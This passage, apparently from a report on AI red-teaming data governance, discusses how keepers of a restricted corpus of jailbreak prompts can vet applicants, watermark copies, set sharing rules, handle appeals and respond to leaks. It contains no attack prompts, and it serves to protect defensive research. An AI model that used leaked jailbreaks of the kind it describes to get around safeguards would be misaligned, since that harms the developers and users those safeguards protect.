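An access form does little unless somebody checks the answers. The keeper should confirm an applicant's identity using contact details found independently, such as in a university directory, rather than those in the application.

The applicant should then explain in one page what they want to do and which layers they need. Someone training a classifier may need 30 examples of each tactic, while someone studying which languages attackers use may need only the labels. If people receive less than the whole set, most leaks will also be partial.

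The keeper can help some applicants without sending them any prompts. For example, the owner of a new classifier could upload it to the keeper's computer, which would run it on the prompts and return only the overall scores. The owner would have to trust the keeper with the classifier, and couldn't examine individual mistakes. But a small firm that only wants a fair test might accept these limits.

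When people receive files, the keeper should log who downloaded which version and when, and store the log separately from the prompts. The log will be most useful after a leak, when the keeper has to work out who might have had the leaked file.

Marked copies can further narrow the search for the source of a leak. The keeper chooses 20 places in the notes that accompany the prompts and writes two equally good wordings for each. This gives more than a million combinations, and every recipient gets a different one. Eight places would be enough to tell 200 recipients apart, but the extra ones help if only part of the file leaks. The keeper shouldn't vary the prompts themselves, because a small change might stop one from working and spoil an experiment.

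Leaking only the prompts removes those marks, so the keeper could also add five harmless dummy prompts to each copy, using different ones for each recipient. In a set of 10,000, the dummies would change a measured success rate by at most about 0.05 percentage points, and recipients should know that their copy contains them. Two recipients who compare their files can find both kinds of mark. A mark shows whose copy leaked but not who leaked it, since a thief may have taken the copy from the recipient's laptop.

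The onward-sharing rules should cover more than the original file. Recipients shouldn't merge the prompts into another corpus, pass them to colleagues who haven't applied, or publish a model trained to write similar attacks, since the model might reproduce the originals. They should be free to publish overall results, describe tactics, and warn any developer whose model is vulnerable, without asking the keeper before giving that warning. When the project ends, they should delete the files but keep a list of hashes so that others can identify which prompts they used.

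### Do these rules favour insiders?

Rules like these are easiest to meet for people at well-known universities and companies. They have official email addresses, colleagues who can vouch for them and lawyers who can read an agreement. A hobbyist may have only a pseudonym, even after finding more jailbreaks than any of them. Partnership on AI recognises that people from different cultures may disagree about what is too risky to publish. If the keepers all come from a few American institutions, they may have a narrow idea of which applicants are trustworthy.

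The objection is partly right, but open release isn't the only answer to it. Keepers could accept other evidence of good faith, such as earlier reports to developers, public defensive work or references from two people who already have access. An applicant who uses a pseudonym could prove their identity to an independent organisation, which would tell the keeper only that it had checked. Newcomers could start with old prompts and apply for recent ones after completing a project.

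They also need a way to appeal refusals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose independent appeals for severity grades, and the same process would work for access. The keeper would give a reason for each refusal within, say, 14 days, and somebody without a stake in the corpus would hear the appeal. The keeper would also publish the share of independent and institutional applicants it accepted. If it accepted 90% of professors and 5% of everyone else, outsiders would have evidence for their complaint.

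A hundred applications at four hours each take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, which is where the $20,000 in the calculation came from. A university group without that time could ask a larger archive to manage access. It shouldn't save time by accepting only people it already knows.

Some outsiders will still fail the checks through no fault of their own, which is a good reason to restrict as little as possible. For an old collection where vetting would prevent perhaps $8,000 of harm, the keeper cannot justify turning anyone away.

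### Planning for a leak

The keeper should write the leak plan before sending out the first copy, with a named person in charge and an emergency contact at each affected developer. When a possible leak appears, that person should:

1. Compare the leaked file with the original, using hashes, marks and a sample of the prompts, to find out whether it is real and how much is missing.
2. Send the affected developers every leaked prompt that worked when the keeper last tested it, without waiting to find the culprit.
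3. Suspend downloads and ask recipients to check their systems.
4. Ask the websites hosting the file to remove it.
5. Tell the public what kind of material escaped and which models it affects, without linking to it.

The second step matters most because it shortens the time the prompts work. If the competition entries leaked and developers blocked them in three days instead of 30, the cost would fall from $180,000 to $18,000. Removing the file from websites would reduce the number of extra attackers, but some people would already have copies.

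The keeper should suspend the recipient whose marks appear in the leaked file, but hear their explanation before deciding on a ban. Someone who reports a stolen laptop within an hour has given the prompt warning that the keeper needs. If reporting a loss leads to an automatic ban, the next person may keep quiet.

A leak can also weaken the case for keeping the original restricted. The leaked jailbreaks now have the maximum discoverability score, and attackers who want them can probably get them. If the file has spread widely, restrictions may mainly keep it from defenders who obey the rules. The keeper should repeat the calculation with the new numbers and may decide to give more defenders access, or publish the prompts that no longer work. Any layers that didn't leak, such as the generating code, should keep their current restrictions.
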